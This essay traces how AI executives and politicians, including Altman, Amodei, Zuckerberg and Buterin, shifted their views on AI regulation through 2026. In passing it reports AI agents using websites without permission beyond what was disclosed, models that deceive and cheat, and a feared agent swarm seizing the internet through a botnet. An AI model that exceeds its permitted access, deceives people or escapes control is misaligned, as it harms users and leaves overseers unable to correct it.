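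Altman still disagrees with Amodei about who should be able to use AI. In October he told Politico there was "a lot of daylight" between them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits*. He would not restrict the technology even if doing so meant no major hacks, misuse or scams. He thinks people will do far more good than harm with it. He made an exception for "the really catastrophic risks" (Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*), and he counts loss of control among them.

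So he accepted the argument about risk but still preferred wide access. He can hold both views because he wants strict rules for catastrophes and light ones for everything else. But a major hack could itself be a catastrophe. Anthropic's draft bill sets the threshold at $1 billion of damage, so the two companies might agree on the principle but disagree about the amount.

In his September post, Altman named loss of control and concentrated power, the worry he raised at the Security Council, as the two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong (The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). Concentrated power is a convenient worry for the head of a company that wants to sell AI to as many people as possible. OpenAI still wants Congress to leave open weights out of any frontier safety law.

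### Anthropic: tests, then transparency, then tests again

Amodei's position changed in a similar way. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, and he compared them with cars and aeroplanes. A year later Anthropic asked Scott Wiener to make SB 1047 rely less on state supervision before a disaster. In January 2026 Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would damage civilisation (Axios, *Anthropic's warning to the world*, 2026), but he still said that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

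By 10 June Amodei had changed his mind, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He argued that qualified third parties should test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government, he wrote, should be able to block or reverse a release. He compared frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, much as he had three years earlier.

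He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic had seen with its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements could direct 95% of the company's effort to things that mattered little and still miss some of the biggest risks. He therefore had mixed feelings about SB 1047. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model showed how dangerous AI could be to computer security, so he thought legislators could now write rules for a known risk.

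This is a sensible reason to change one's preferred policy while still thinking the danger is high. But Amodei also wrote that the milder policies "felt like all that was possible", so Anthropic's earlier requests partly reflected what it thought politicians would accept. Its public positions in 2024 and 2025 are therefore an unreliable guide to how dangerous its leaders thought AI was.

Within days, the administration's order tested his trust in government by leading Anthropic to take its newest models offline. Amodei had asked for this kind of power, though with protection against political favouritism. In November he again proposed that a regulator should be able to ban the release of a model that was too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If he had only been fitting his policy to his company's interests, he would probably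 have stopped proposing this after June.

#### The weakened promise to pause

Anthropic's own conduct moved in the other direction for a while. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, used to commit the company to pausing development if those safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

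Amodei had published his warning about civilisation only the month before, so he can't have thought the danger had shrunk. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead. This claim about competitors may well be true, but a company that simply didn't want to fall behind would say the same thing.

#### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the whole industry down, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since roughly that summer, AI had been helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become much faster. The Hugging Face break-in had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds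 of billions of dollars of damage.

He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do so regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and limits, and governments would try to reach an agreement with China. He still supported export controls on chips.

Amodei denied that the people who wanted a pause in 2023 had been right. He wrote that the value of a pause always depended on what researchers would do with the extra time, and that the models of 2023 were too weak for them to learn much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying those models with learning human psychology from bacteria. Because current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, he argued, another year or two of study would now be quite valuable.

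According to this argument, the value of a delay depends on what researchers can learn during it. Someone could accept the argument without raising their estimate of the danger. Its weakness is that it justifies delay only once models are dangerous enough to be worth studying. A supporter of the 2023 letter could reply that governments also needed time then to build the agencies and treaties they still lack.

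On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law with five elements, including outside evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei's account of the delay is narrower than that of Common Dreams, which called it a halt. According to UA.News, smaller research projects continued, and he said no safety incident had caused the delay.

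He still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, in the newsletter thezvi, asks whether he would want a pause if every country joined it. The answer would show how far his opposition depends on distrust of China rather than on his view of the technology. If he said yes, better inspections could persuade him to support a treaty like MIRI's. If he said no, he and MIRI would disagree about the danger itself.

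The obvious rival explanation is money, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published the September essay. One reading at the time, as Alberto puts it in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was that the essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". Alberto also thinks a speed limit for everyone would help keep Anthropic and OpenAI in front, because the two American companies now dominate the frontier.

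Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, and the second essay followed 11 days later. Amodei warned investors before they bought shares, which weakens the marketing explanation, since slower development usually means slower sales. But he announced the actual delay only after the company had their money.

The promise about evaluators is harder to dismiss as advertising, because outsiders can check whether it is kept. According to thezvi, the laboratories have only partly kept it so far, letting evaluators in but withholding some of the access that employees have, to protect trade secrets.

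### Zuckerberg: open until it gets dangerous or expensive

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that publishing them didn't undercut Meta's business. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

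In a podcast interview in April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would stop publishing models if their abilities changed in a way that made publishing them irresponsible. His later change of position was therefore consistent with his stated principle, and he could attribute it to new facts.

Meta's commercial position had changed. Llama 4, the open model it released in April 2025, had disappointed developers. In June Meta paid about $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang. It was also offering some researchers enormous pay. The more a company spends on a model, the more it gives up by publishing the weights. Zuckerberg named no dangerous ability that had appeared between the two essays, so cost seems at least as good an explanation as safety.

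Throughout these years he trusted the same institution, Meta. In 2024 and 2025 the company itself was to decide what was safe to publish, and it still decides whether to publish even under the White House accord he signed in September 2026.

### People who moved against their own side

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, comes from a movement that distrusts central control. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he took the risk of extinction seriously, but he noted that a multinational consortium like the one Hausenloy and colleagues proposed could turn into a minimal world government. He thought the consortium's main practical problem was that people didn't trust any particular body to run it. He preferred to speed up technologies that help defenders, such as secure software and protection against disease.

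In January 2025 he wrote that this wasn't enough. Some people he took seriously expected AI to match humans within about three years and to far exceed them three years after that, so he thought the world also had to be able to slow down. He would start with liability. If that proved too weak, he favoured a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI computers would need fresh digital signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running.

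The signatures would cover all of these computers or none, so an official couldn't switch off a company he disliked and spare its rivals, as people suspected the American government of doing in June 2026. Buterin had adopted a far more drastic remedy than most progressives want, and had designed it to reflect his distrust of governments. His interests explain little of this change, because he runs no leading AI company, though the remedy does suit his career-long work on digital signatures.

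Jay Obernolte's shift looks more like bargaining. In May 2025 the California Republican voted for the budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium. By July 2026 he was sponsoring the FRONTIER Act with a Democrat, despite the White House's doubts about strict requirements. He has wanted one national standard throughout, and he needs Democratic votes to get it. He hasn't agreed to the November changes that would let states go further, so he still seems to want preemption but to be willing to concede more for it.

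Not every surprising supporter of AI regulation had changed position. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, was among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at Altman's hearing in May 2023, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But he had already said in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that he was working with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren on tougher regulation of social media companies. In July 2023 the two proposed a commission that would license the largest technology platforms.

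### People who didn't move

Trump said in September that he wasn't downplaying the danger (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026)), but he rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". He believes limits would hold American companies back against Chinese ones and that the existing police and courts are a sufficient safeguard, according to the Hungarian outlet Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026). His administration had already held back two companies' models in June, so his officials' actions changed more than his stated position.

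His view is consistent if he weighs the risks as the nationalist in the earlier example did. But police and courts mostly act after a crime, so relying on them makes sense for fraud and ordinary hacking but much less for an AI system that no one can switch off.

Alberto reports that the Chinese government also rejected Amodei's plan, calling it a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to shut China out of AI governance. The government objected mainly to the proposed remedy, which kept the chip controls. Two months later Xi asked Trump for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, so he presumably thought the danger was real.

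### Danger, institution or remedy

The table applies the same test to each person, using what they said and did at the time. The entries on danger are the least certain, because people rarely give a number.

| Person | View of the danger | Whom they trust | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 to 2025 | No stated change | Less trust in a federal licensing agency | From licences to light rules |
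| Altman, 2025 to 2026 | Higher | Congress, with the states until it acts | Mandatory tests and a slower pace |
| Amodei, January to June 2026 | Already high, now more specific | Still neither governments nor companies alone | From transparency to power to block a model |
| Amodei, June to November 2026 | Higher and nearer | The same | A slower pace for the whole industry |
| Zuckerberg, 2024 to 2025 | Higher for superintelligence, he said | Meta, as before | Less open release |
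| Buterin, 2023 to 2025 | High as before, but sooner | Still no single body | Liability and an emergency brake |
| Obernolte, 2025 to 2026 | Unclear | Congress, as before | Federal duties added to preemption |
| Trump, 2026 | Not downplaying it, he says | Police and courts | Voluntary measures |

Almost everyone in the table changed which remedy they favored, but hardly anyone came to trust a different kind of institution. Altman is the main exception. He moved away from federal officials and then back towards them as the party in power and the public mood changed. Dean Ball fits the same pattern as Amodei and Buterin, since he came to see more danger but distrusted the state as much as before. Sanders does too, because his new fear of losing control of AI gave him another reason to restrain companies he already distrusted.

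#### Incidents, elections and share sales

The break-ins of July 2026 came too late to explain most of these changes. By 10 June, Amodei was already asking for power to block models, and Obernolte released his first bipartisan draft that month. Zuckerberg and Buterin had moved a year or more before. The timing fits the September calls to slow down much better, but much else happened in those weeks. OpenAI had just released Astra, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, and the midterms were two months away. Reuters had also found that OpenAI's agents had used more websites without permission than the company had disclosed, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned in public and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

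The two companies hardened their positions on 30 November, after the midterms and Anthropic's listing. They might have softened them if the election or the share sale had been their main motive, so this is some evidence that the summer's events really alarmed their leaders. The evidence is weaker because Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which gave companies more reason than before to sound willing to accept rules.

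The share sales themselves are a poor explanation, because they could have moved a company's position in either direction. Investors may dislike a company that promises to grow more slowly, or they may like one that seems too important to fail and whose rivals must follow the same rules.

The cases also aren't independent. Altman endorsed Amodei's first essay within days, and he and Brockman published their own within hours of the second. The companies compete for the same staff and customers, and Amodei says he counts on rivals copying Anthropic when job candidates praise its practices. The eight cases in the table may therefore reflect only four or five separate decisions. The table also covers only famous people who changed position or whose refusal made news. It would leave out an official who read the same reports in August and quietly kept her view, so it can't show how often evidence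 about AI changes minds.

The people who changed position gave these reasons themselves, with help from their communications staff, and their accounts tend to favor them. Lehane now counts OpenAI as a supporter of a law it didn't endorse at the time. Amodei describes transparency as the right approach for its day but omits that he asked the Senate for mandatory tests in 2023. Statements made at the time are better evidence than later explanations, and actions that require a sacrifice are better than either. OpenAI says it paused training in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic has delayed a model. However, Brockman helped fund the super PAC that campaigned for light regulation.

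Lehane wrote that OpenAI expects to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Companies must report to Congress every quarter what they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on. The reports don't include which side a company took, so reporters and congressional staff will have to find that out when the FRONTIER Act comes back in January.
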